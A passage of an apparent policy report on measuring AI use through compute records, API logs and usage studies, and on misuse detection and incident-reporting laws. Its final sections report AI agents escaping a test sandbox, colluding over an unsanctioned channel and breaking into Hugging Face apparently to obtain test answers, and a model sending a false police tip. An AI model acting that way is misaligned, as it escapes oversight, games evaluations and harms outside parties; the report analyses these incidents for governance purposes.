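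Like Google, a hospital that runs a model on its own computer has no cloud bill. Leaving out one such machine hardly affects a national total, but a total without Google would be nearly useless as a measure of AI use.

### Work split between providers

Each provider knows only its own share of a customer's computing. If the customer in the earlier example rented the same number of chips from each of four providers, each provider would record 3.1 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the old American reporting threshold. The customer's total would be about 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

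*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting computing work across cloud providers to the way criminals split up financial transactions to evade money-laundering rules. This is hard to detect unless providers share information, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Training across several sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. Newer methods require far less data exchange, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The method therefore works for models of that size, but the largest models are much bigger, and there is no evidence here that anyone could train a leading model this way.

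The same paper reports a broader objection from a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing". A government could therefore control it only by controlling computing in general, which Mueller calls unrealistic at best. The objection is strongest against a scheme meant to catch every offender. Statistics on a country's AI use would still be useful if they missed some small operators.

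Deployment is easier to split across cloud providers than training. Copies of a finished model can answer requests without communicating with each other, so a company can run one in each of ten clouds for ordinary reasons, such as price or protection against an outage. Officials compiling statistics would mainly have to add up the company's use across providers, and they would need a common identifier, such as a company registration number, to match its records. They would also have to avoid counting a chip twice when one provider rents it to another, which then rents it to the company.

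### Users behind the customer

The compute provider's customer is often not the user of the AI. When the software company runs an open-weight model for 300 hospitals, the provider has one account, in the software company's name. An official who sorted the records by industry would count all of that computing under software and none under health care.

Location causes a similar error. The provider records the region of the data centre, but a hospital in Portugal may be using machines in Ireland. A table of computing by region would show where the chips are, which is useful for planning electricity supply but a poor guide to where people use AI.

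When a software company uses cloud computing to serve hospitals, only that company can attribute the computing to hospitals. A statistical office could ask large cloud customers to break down their use by their clients' industry, though the answers would be harder to check than cloud bills.

### Gains made after training

Many proposals for monitoring computing focus on training, on the assumption that the most dangerous models need the most computing to train. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters that somebody monitors and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous.

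*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, challenges the second condition. It argues that a growing share of progress comes from improvements made without changing the base model. Without adding to the training total, a user can let a model work longer on each problem, build it into a system with tools and other models, or give it access to restricted data.

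Examples suggest that using more computing on each answer can greatly improve a model's performance. One technique for doing this let a model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using between 1.5 and 2.5 times more tokens. These results come from particular tests and don't establish that small models can catch up at everything.

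Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what users can achieve, since many of the most impressive systems rely on a leading model. They accept that base models remain important, and want governments to keep overseeing them while adding other forms of oversight. They also argue that as cheaper models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability even if the best models stay ahead.

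If they are right, training records become less informative and inference records more so, because the extra computing appears on somebody's cloud bill when the model is used. A provider could look for unusual surges, such as one from a customer using AI to search software for security flaws. But Goemans and colleagues doubt that such a surge would stand out. A company testing its own software would do much the same work, and heavy use of AI is now common, so a large bill is weak evidence of anything. They see more promise in combining several signals, and say nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is technically, legally and commercially feasible.

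### What the European Union collects from data centres

The European Union already collects some figures from data centres for energy policy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the operator of any data centre whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May.

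If a chip and its share of the server need about one kilowatt, the European threshold corresponds to roughly 500 AI chips. The 2023 American order also required reports on large computing clusters, but only above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example. The European rule therefore covers much smaller sites, including sites that companies run for themselves, which don't appear in cloud bills.

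Operators report energy and water use, floor area, the capacity of their servers and storage, and the volume of data entering and leaving. They don't report who their customers are, how many AI chips they have, or how much of their work is AI. The 10,000 chips in the example would add about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours over 90 days, but this would look the same in the database as electricity used for video streaming or bank records.

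The figures are also slow to arrive. Each report covers the previous calendar year, so an operator need not report electricity used in January 2025 until mid-May 2026, more than 15 months later. A cloud provider would bill for that month's computing within weeks.

The Commission can examine the reports from every site, and each member state can examine those from its own territory. Both must keep data on individual sites confidential and may publish only national and EU totals and averages. They may publish an average for a type or size of data centre only if the group includes at least three sites. The regulation allows European statisticians to reuse the aggregated data. The researcher Papaevangelou asked for anonymised records of individual sites after the Commission had objected to an earlier request on grounds of commercial confidentiality.

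Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many sites, especially older and smaller ones, are not yet equipped to measure what the law requires. Some definitions also distort the results, for example by counting the water that enters a site instead of the water it consumes. If operators struggle to report water, they would probably need time to report utilisation, which is not yet a settled measure.

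The rules are still changing. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission put forward a common scheme for rating data centres, which then went to the European Parliament and Council for two months of scrutiny, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. The Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) adds that a consultation on minimum performance standards runs until 14 December, with a legislative proposal planned for the second quarter of 2027. Both measures cover efficiency and the use of energy and water, but legislators could use the second to add a count of AI chips to the yearly report. That would give governments the first term of the accounting formula for nearly every large site in the Union.

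## API logs: what AI is used for

A compute provider can tell from its chips that a customer is running a finished model, but not whether the customer is a hospital or a fraudster. The model host can often tell, because it receives the text of each request. The host's log is the only company record described so far that can show how much AI is used for each purpose.

### One entry in a log

When the doctor asks for a summary of a note, the host might store an entry like this invented one.

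| Field | Entry | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Account | No. 48213, a software company billed in Ireland | Metadata |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:42:07 | Metadata |
| Model | Medium-sized model, version 3 | Metadata |
| Tokens | 1,700 read, 300 written | Metadata |
| Tool calls | One, to a drug database | Metadata |
| Request | "Summarise this note: man, 67, chest pain, allergic to penicillin…" | Content |
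| Answer | "67-year-old man with chest pain…" | Content |

The host needs most of the metadata to bill the software company, so it has a reason to keep it even if it deletes the text. From the metadata, an official would learn only that a software company in Ireland had used 2,000 tokens. From the content, the official could also learn that the work was medical and that the summary may have omitted an allergy, but this would expose a patient's medical information. A tool call, in which the model uses another program, includes both metadata and content. For example, the model's use of a drug database is metadata, while the drug it looked up is content.

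### What metadata show without the text

OpenRouter, a routing platform with more than 300 models, logs each request its customers make. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used those logs in *State of AI* to study more than 100 trillion tokens without seeing any of the text. They found that open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. The share of weekly tokens from Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks, a shift that payment records would not have shown.

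Aubakirova and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call the platform representative of how people use language models. Few firms use routing platforms, according to Ramp's data, and a firm that wants to switch easily between models is more likely than most to try an open-weight one. The platform's figures are better evidence of how quickly its own customers switch models than of any country's market share.

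OpenRouter had to analyze the content of requests to learn what they were for. It ran Google's text classifier on about 0.25% of requests, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and passed on only the category labels. The sample comes from users who agreed to this in return for a discount, and a company handling medical notes would probably refuse. The character limit could also cause errors, because if the hospital's software begins every request with the same page of instructions, the classifier may never reach the note.

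### How conversations become statistics

Anthropic, which develops the AI assistant Claude, uses a more elaborate method that doesn't start from a fixed list of categories. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns conversations into counts without requiring employees to read them. If a nurse pastes a patient's note into Claude and asks for a summary, the system can count that use without an employee reading the note.

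1. A model reads the conversation and extracts "facets", such as the task, the language and the number of turns. It has instructions to leave out private details, so the task might become "summarise a medical note".
2. Software turns that description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the descriptions into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
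3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details. A further check removes any group whose summary still contains some.
5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy. "Summarise medical notes" might come under "medical documents", and that under "writing assistance".

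An analyst can then see how large each group is and how it varies by language or conversation length. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could easily afford to produce these statistics regularly.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. The system assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real chats are messier, so accuracy on them may be lower.

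Even 94% can distort the figures for a small category. The 5% baseline suggests about 20 categories. Suppose medical work is truly 1% of conversations, and the 6% of errors in every category spread evenly over the other 19:

(1% × 0.94) + (99% × 0.06 ÷ 19) ≈ 1.25%

Clio would then overstate medical work by a quarter. In practice, errors would not be spread evenly across categories, and one that resembles medicine, such as biology, could contribute many more of them. A steady bias matters less for tracking the growth of medical work than for measuring its level.

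The paper also lists errors at each step. The first model may invent details or miss sarcasm, k-means handles unusual topics badly, and a broad title may hide an important subtopic. Clio can't show what a user intended or what happened after the conversation. It also can't show that a kind of use is absent, since rare uses may never form a group. If ten people were planning an attack, the third step would probably drop their conversations. When Anthropic searches for misuse, it therefore runs Clio without the size limits and lets authorised staff trace results to accounts.

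The privacy protections have been tested, but they carry no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. They say that formal methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person, are difficult to apply to written summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives the example of removing groups with fewer than 50 chats.

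### What the companies have published

The first large results came from consumer chatbots. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* says that automated tools classified the messages and researchers did not read them. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an outside account of the study, the leading uses were practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and looking for information (21.3%).

The newest general study of Claude use is Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). Earlier editions each relied on about a week of data (5 to 12 February for the March edition). The June edition uses a continuous sample, which makes it possible to track use by the hour. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a one-week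 sample taken around the deadline would have greatly overstated how common they were over the year.

Anthropic's June report also classified conversations by their main output. Explanations accounted for 17%, documents and reports for 15%, and guidance for 11%. The guidance figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 28.3%, because OpenAI classified messages by what the user wanted. The same exchange could count as guidance in one study and an explanation in the other.

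OpenAI's July 2026 study, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), shows how far a result can depend on such definitions. It examined more than 800,000 work-related messages from Americans in eight groups of occupations, such as sales, law and engineering. These people had stated their occupation when they signed up for a ChatGPT business account. A model read each message, with up to nine earlier ones for context, and matched it to a work activity in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. The researchers then checked whether that activity belonged to the sender's occupation.

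| Type of task | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Common to many occupations, such as writing an email | 61.5% |
| Typical of the sender's own occupation | 21.8% |
| Typical of another occupation | 16.8% |

OpenAI's headline figure is that 43.5% of "occupation-specific" messages concern work from an occupation other than the user's. This figure leaves out the first row (16.8 ÷ (16.8 + 21.8) = 43.5%). Both 16.8% and 43.5% are correct, but 43.5% depends heavily on which activities the researchers treat as common. The sample also excludes messages that match an occupation outside the eight, including health care. If a hospital's finance manager asked about treating a patient, the message would be excluded rather than counted as crossing into another occupation.

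The finding shows a weakness in statistics that infer people's jobs from their requests, since a marketing request may come from a salesperson. Similarly, when Anthropic linked a survey to usage data, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. A labour ministry that relied on task labels would miss most of what managers do with AI. Linking logs to stated occupations is more accurate, but it only covers people who state their occupation. About 30% of Anthropic's 9,700 linked respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

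Frequency is also a poor measure of importance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes an analysis of 207,049 research sessions, in which data analysis was the task in 33.7% of Claude sessions. But scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Chin and Richmond warn that they can't tell whether anyone used ChatGPT's output, how good it was, or how much time it saved.

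The studies also cover different users, periods and units, so a government could not simply add them together.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Notable exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What ChatGPT Users Want*, on OpenAI's study | May 2024 to July 2025 | 1.58 million messages | Business accounts |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | November 2024 to November 2025 | More than 100 trillion tokens | Requests sent directly to a model host |
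| Anthropic, June report | Spring 2026 | Conversations sampled every day | API requests that reach Claude through another company |
| Chin and Richmond | Published July 2026 | More than 800,000 work messages | Users outside the US; most occupations |

### An index of AI use by sector

Brookings' *Counting AI* (corresponding author Christos Makridis, Arizona State University and Gallup) proposes combining providers' records into a Generative AI Intensity Index, an idea it credits to the policy group SeedAI. Providers already count tokens or queries. They would match their customers to industry codes and locations, remove identifying details, and report only totals by industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, could set common rules for counting.

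The data would arrive much faster than most official statistics, and firms wouldn't have to fill out a new form. If AI use surged in legal services, officials could prepare retraining before jobs disappeared. Brookings proposes keeping the Census survey as a benchmark, because the index would measure how intensively users work with AI but not how many firms don't use it.

A token from a small model is not equivalent to one from a large model, and an image generator may not produce tokens at all. The proposal would therefore convert every provider's figures into "normalized token equivalents" (NTEs). It leaves the conversion open, but a simple version would multiply each provider's tokens by a weight and add the results:

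NTEs = (weight A × tokens from A) + (weight B × tokens from B)

Suppose hospitals use two providers. Between the first and second quarters, their use of provider A falls from 60 billion tokens to 50 billion, while their use of provider B rises from 40 billion to 80 billion. B's model costs a tenth as much per token as A's, but uses 4,000 tokens to summarise a note that A's model summarises in 2,000.

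| Weights | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token counts equally (A = 1, B = 1) | 100 billion | 130 billion | +30% |
| By notes summarised (A = 1, B = 0.5) | 80 billion | 90 billion | +12.5% |
| By price (A = 1, B = 0.1) | 64 billion | 58 billion | −9.4% |

The same logs can show rapid growth, modest growth or a decline, depending on how tokens are weighted. If the hospitals used AI only for summaries, the number of notes rose from 40 million to 45 million, so the middle row is right for an economist studying their work. The price weights describe spending at constant prices. Someone planning electricity supply would need another set, based on the computing each model uses per token. The "notes" weights are the hardest to obtain because the statistician must know what the tokens were for, and the ratio might be quite different for writing code.

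Anthropic's June report offers some support for using tokens to measure economic activity. In work conversations, tasks typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those typical of the worst-paid third. But the relationship is loose. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. An index built on tokens could therefore understate AI's importance in a pharmacy where staff consulted it about every prescription.

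A host that assigned industry codes to its direct customers would count the hospital's summaries under software, as a compute provider would. The index would also count a request twice if both OpenRouter and the model host reported it.

### China's daily token total

China already publishes a national token count. Liu Liehong, head of its National Data Administration, said that daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion by the end of the year and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the Fujian government (2026). TechNode's *China authority says daily AI token usage exceeds 140 trillion in March* (2026) reports that a deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics cited the March figure at an official briefing. Securities Times' *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that daily use had passed 500 trillion by June.

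These figures are official, but it is unclear how they are collected. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) traces the 2025 figures to the report of the national data resource survey. The National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), which sets the rules for that survey, makes it compulsory for state-owned companies, data and AI firms above a certain size, and large firms with their own data centres, among others. Respondents must report by 28 February on the previous calendar year, and the government may use data that identify them for statistical purposes only.

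On the January 2025 forms, data and AI firms report how many large models they have and how many times a week those models are used, but the forms have no line for tokens. The administration may have added one for the later survey, but an annual survey that closes in February could not have produced a figure for March. Officials must have another source for the daily totals, perhaps direct reports from the largest model hosts.

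The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. The 2025 total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens averages about 58 trillion a day. If daily use had grown at a steady percentage rate from 1 trillion to 100 trillion, the average would have been about 21 trillion and the annual total less than 8 quadrillion. Growth may have been concentrated early in the year, or the annual and daily figures may count different things. Between March and June 2026, the daily total rose more than 3.5-fold, after rising about 40% in the previous three months. Securities Times names no agency or method for the June figure. In November, Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave "more than 500 trillion" as the latest number.

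The Chinese total therefore resembles the proposed American index in its unit and speed, but it is published as a single national number, so it doesn't show whether the growth comes from hospitals or game studios.

### How agents inflate token counts

Some of the growth reflects a change in how people use AI. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) links the increase to agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps), because one instruction to an agent can trigger several requests to a model. The model may also have to process everything from the earlier steps again at each new step.

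Suppose a model summarises a hospital note by reading 2,000 tokens and writing 500, for a total of 2,500. An agent instead takes ten steps to check the note against the patient's records, writing 500 tokens at each step and rereading all the earlier text. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 2,500 at the second and 6,500 at the tenth. In total it reads 42,500 tokens and writes 5,000, so the log records 47,500 tokens, 19 times as many. The doctor still gets one summary, which may be safer but is unlikely to be worth 19 times as much.

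Counting only the tokens a model writes would reduce the problem, but in the example the agent's output is still ten times higher. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) uses this measure, reporting that the top 10% of firms generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. Output counts may also include text that a model writes for itself while reasoning, as they do in OpenRouter's data.

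Agents also make conversations harder to count. Anthropic found that people who produced a blog post or article in its chat products typically went through 13 rounds of messages, while those who used its coding agent, Claude Code, typically gave one instruction. Counting messages would make the agent's users look less active, even though they delegated more of the work. Anthropic concedes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's own staff have also moved to agents. Until August 2025, they used less than a tenth of their tokens on its coding agent, Codex, which has since become the main AI tool in every department, including legal.

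### Uses that never reach the published figures

Some customers have agreements under which the host does not retain their data, and Anthropic excludes them from its Clio analyses. A company that processes medical notes has more reason than most to want such an agreement, so some sectors are probably undercounted more than others. If health care sent 10% of a host's requests, and half of those were covered by such agreements while no other sector's were, health care would make up only about 5.3% of the remaining requests (5 ÷ 95). The host could correct much of this error using its billing records, but it would have to assume that the excluded requests served the same purposes as the visible ones.

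API logs don't capture requests to models that an organization, such as a hospital, runs on its own computers. Open-weight models account for a third of OpenRouter's tokens, but that share includes only models hosted by a third party. The logs can't be used to estimate how many tokens the same models process on private machines. For statistical purposes, surveys that ask firms whether they run models themselves could fill part of this gap.

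Companies also choose which results to release. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competitors could learn about a provider's customers from usage data, which gives the provider a reason to keep even useful findings private. OpenAI did not publish figures by country until August 2026, in *From asking to doing*. Anthropic's dashboard was still dated June in mid-November, although the company's systems sample conversations every day.

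Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that companies' analyses often answer the companies' own questions instead of other researchers'. In a pilot earlier that year, three outside groups designed studies of Claude's use, and Anthropic collected the data and gave them aggregate results to analyse. The groups could choose the questions, but they still had to trust Anthropic's sampling and classification. A statistical office would also need categories and coverage to stay the same from one period to the next, and a company that publishes voluntarily can change either at any time.

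## How signs of dangerous use reach the authorities

Anthropic's published statistics leave out groups as small as ten people, so ten people planning an attack would not appear in them. To find such a group, a company has to search its logs for individual accounts. It then has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company.

Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’*, proposed such searches before ChatGPT existed. They suggested that model hosts could start with their billing records and also examine requests and answers. They warned that an unusual pattern would often indicate only possible misuse. They also expected some hosts to be reluctant to monitor, since customers may object and monitoring may increase a host's own legal liability.

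### From an automated flag to a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT.

1. Software scans conversations and account behaviour. Some tools look for matches with known material, while others are models that judge what a conversation is about.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context, including the messages around it and the account's behaviour over time. Many flags may turn out to be harmless.
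3. If the user has seriously broken the rules, OpenAI closes the account and tries to close any others the user has. The user can appeal.
4. Staff investigate a small number of cases that suggest serious harm outside the chat, and consult mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Most cases end with a ban, so no government hears of them.

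This process is harder for requests that arrive through an API. If somebody typed a threat into the hospital's software, the host's flag would show the software company's account number, so the host would have to ask the company who the user was.

Companies also publish selected cases. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). One group of accounts wrote advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, and OpenAI believed the scheme was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Reuters also reported that other accounts posed as law firms and American law enforcement to approach fraud victims.

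These cases are good evidence that logs can expose organised fraud that payment records would be very unlikely to reveal. How much of the fraud a company catches remains unclear, because it can only publish what it finds. OpenAI also saw only part of the activity, since several of the users combined ChatGPT with social media and other tools. Reuters does not say how long the accounts were active before OpenAI banned them, which matters for victims. If a company took three months to notice a scheme that defrauded 300 people a month, the scheme would already have about 900 victims.

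### Why raw alerts would overwhelm a government

A government could avoid depending on the company's judgement by demanding every automated flag. Suppose people hold a billion conversations with a chatbot, of which 100 are dangerous. The company's filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

true flags = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false flags = 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

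The filter wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, but only about one flag in 11,000 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless conversation in 11 million.

Officials who received these flags would hold a million private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. Reading them would take about 83,000 hours at five minutes each. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so they might have a billion conversations within a week or two. If they did so in a week, the government would need more than 2,000 full-time readers to keep up, and the 90 dangerous conversations would be in the same queue as the rest.

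Human review inside the company changes the numbers greatly. Suppose a first reviewer and then an investigator each pass on 90% of the dangerous conversations they see and 1% of the harmless ones.

| After this stage | Dangerous conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated filter | 90 | 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
| First reviewer | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
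| Investigator | 73 | 100 | 42% |

The police would receive 173 cases, which they could probably handle. But 27 of the 100 dangerous conversations would never reach them, and each extra stage takes time. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that errors at each stage are unrelated. A screenwriter's realistic murder plot that the software flags by mistake may also fool the reviewer.

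American companies do send one kind of report in bulk, on suspected child sexual exploitation. OpenAI sent 126,597 of these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. NCMEC, a non-profit clearing house, reviews the reports and passes them to the police. The total overstates the number of cases because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, and the total includes later additions to reports.

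This arrangement works less well for planned violence. An image of abuse is itself illegal, and software can compare it with images that investigators already know. But a sentence about shooting people could come from an attacker, a novelist or a frightened teenager, and a reviewer needs the rest of the conversation to judge which.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that OpenAI's software had flagged the suspect's chats and employees had reviewed them. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company closed the account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. It did not tell the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning"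 that met its threshold.

The decision seems to have divided OpenAI's staff. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, in which the law firm Edelson relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The filter had therefore worked, and people had recognised a problem at the first review, but the case stopped at the decision about whether to refer it.

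Canada's justice minister threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. O'Leary replied that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts to police, to allow for users who never mention a target, method or time. She said the company would refer the shooter's account if it found it today. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

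It is easy to write a rule that would have caught a known attacker. O'Leary does not say how many other accounts the new criteria would send to the police, and referring ten others would be very different from referring 10,000. The letter promised transparency about referrals, but OpenAI's transparency page gives no figure for those involving planned violence.

The attacker also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public, and then told the police. Closing an account may therefore do little to stop a determined person, and it can also prevent the company from seeing what that person does next.

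A company that shares data with the police may still withhold it from the rest of government. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

Police can also start with a suspect and ask a company for that person's logs, usually with a subpoena or warrant. Global Network Initiative's *“Hard” Governance in AI Deployment* notes that such demands have begun in the United States and Britain. They are growing quickly, according to OpenAI's figures.

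| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For account data without content | 224 | 620 |
| For content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Even the 2026 totals are very small compared with the number of users. These requests help with people the police already suspect, but nobody outside OpenAI suspected that the first Tumbler Ridge account was dangerous when the company closed it.

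### What the reporting laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". All three define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. An event has to fit one of four descriptions:

- Somebody steals a model's weights (its parameters), and this results in death or injury.
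- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model contributes to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for instance by helping to create a biological weapon.
- A model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

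The Tumbler Ridge shooting would probably not have qualified even if it had happened in California. The attacker misused a chatbot account, but nobody stole or lost control of a model, and eight deaths are far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

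| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
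| EU AI Act, Article 91 | A request from the Commission | Set in the request | The Commission |

The California deadlines come from Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the New York law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All developers of such models must report incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team in November.

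The public won't see the reports in either state. California's statute, as published by CounselStack, exempts them from the state's public records law but allows the state to pass them to the federal government. CalMatters (2025) reports that the legislature and governor will receive the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, and that starting in 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a report about the incidents.

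### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its unreleased and recently released models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to their test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned channel to communicate between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

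The victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the attack first, announcing on 16 July that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report any of this. Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth description could apply, and each part of it is disputable. The models bypassed restrictions, but it isn't clear that they tried to hide this from OpenAI. The test was designed to measure hacking, though not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest part to meet is the materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the harm was limited and any more capable model could arguably raise the risk.

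At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because its law uses the same definition of a reportable event.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that these laws get the order backwards. A company must report only once it knows that a model deceived it or that the risk of catastrophe has risen, but officials often need a report and an investigation to establish either. Even when an incident is reportable, officials would learn little from the report, because the state laws require not much more than the date and a short summary. The Office of Emergency Services replied to such criticism that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That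 is reasonable for an ordinary breach, such as the theft of customers' passwords, but less persuasive when a developer's own models attack another company.

OpenAI voluntarily published an account and let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but it set the limits of their investigation. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were, and that they looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. A regulator would especially want to know what OpenAI knew in May and what it did about it. If the law had required even a short notice then, officials could have asked about the sandbox nearly two months before the break-in.

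### Incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led to others. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 records from its cybersecurity tests and announced on 30 July that some of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Such reviews of old records can happen long after the event.

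On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic described further actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In July, for example, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune, Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

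A false tip that injures nobody doesn't fit any of the four descriptions in the state laws, and would be hard to call a serious incident under the EU's definition. Anthropic could therefore have taken two months to disclose the tip, or never disclosed it, without missing a deadline in the table. Yet a detective who believed the tip could have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person.

Detection should be easier here than in users' chats. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A model that leaves its sandbox has done something wrong whatever its purpose, so the reviewer has less to interpret. There are also far fewer records. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of 141,000 test records, staff would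 check 141 false alarms, compared with a million in the chatbot example.

### When the Commission asks first

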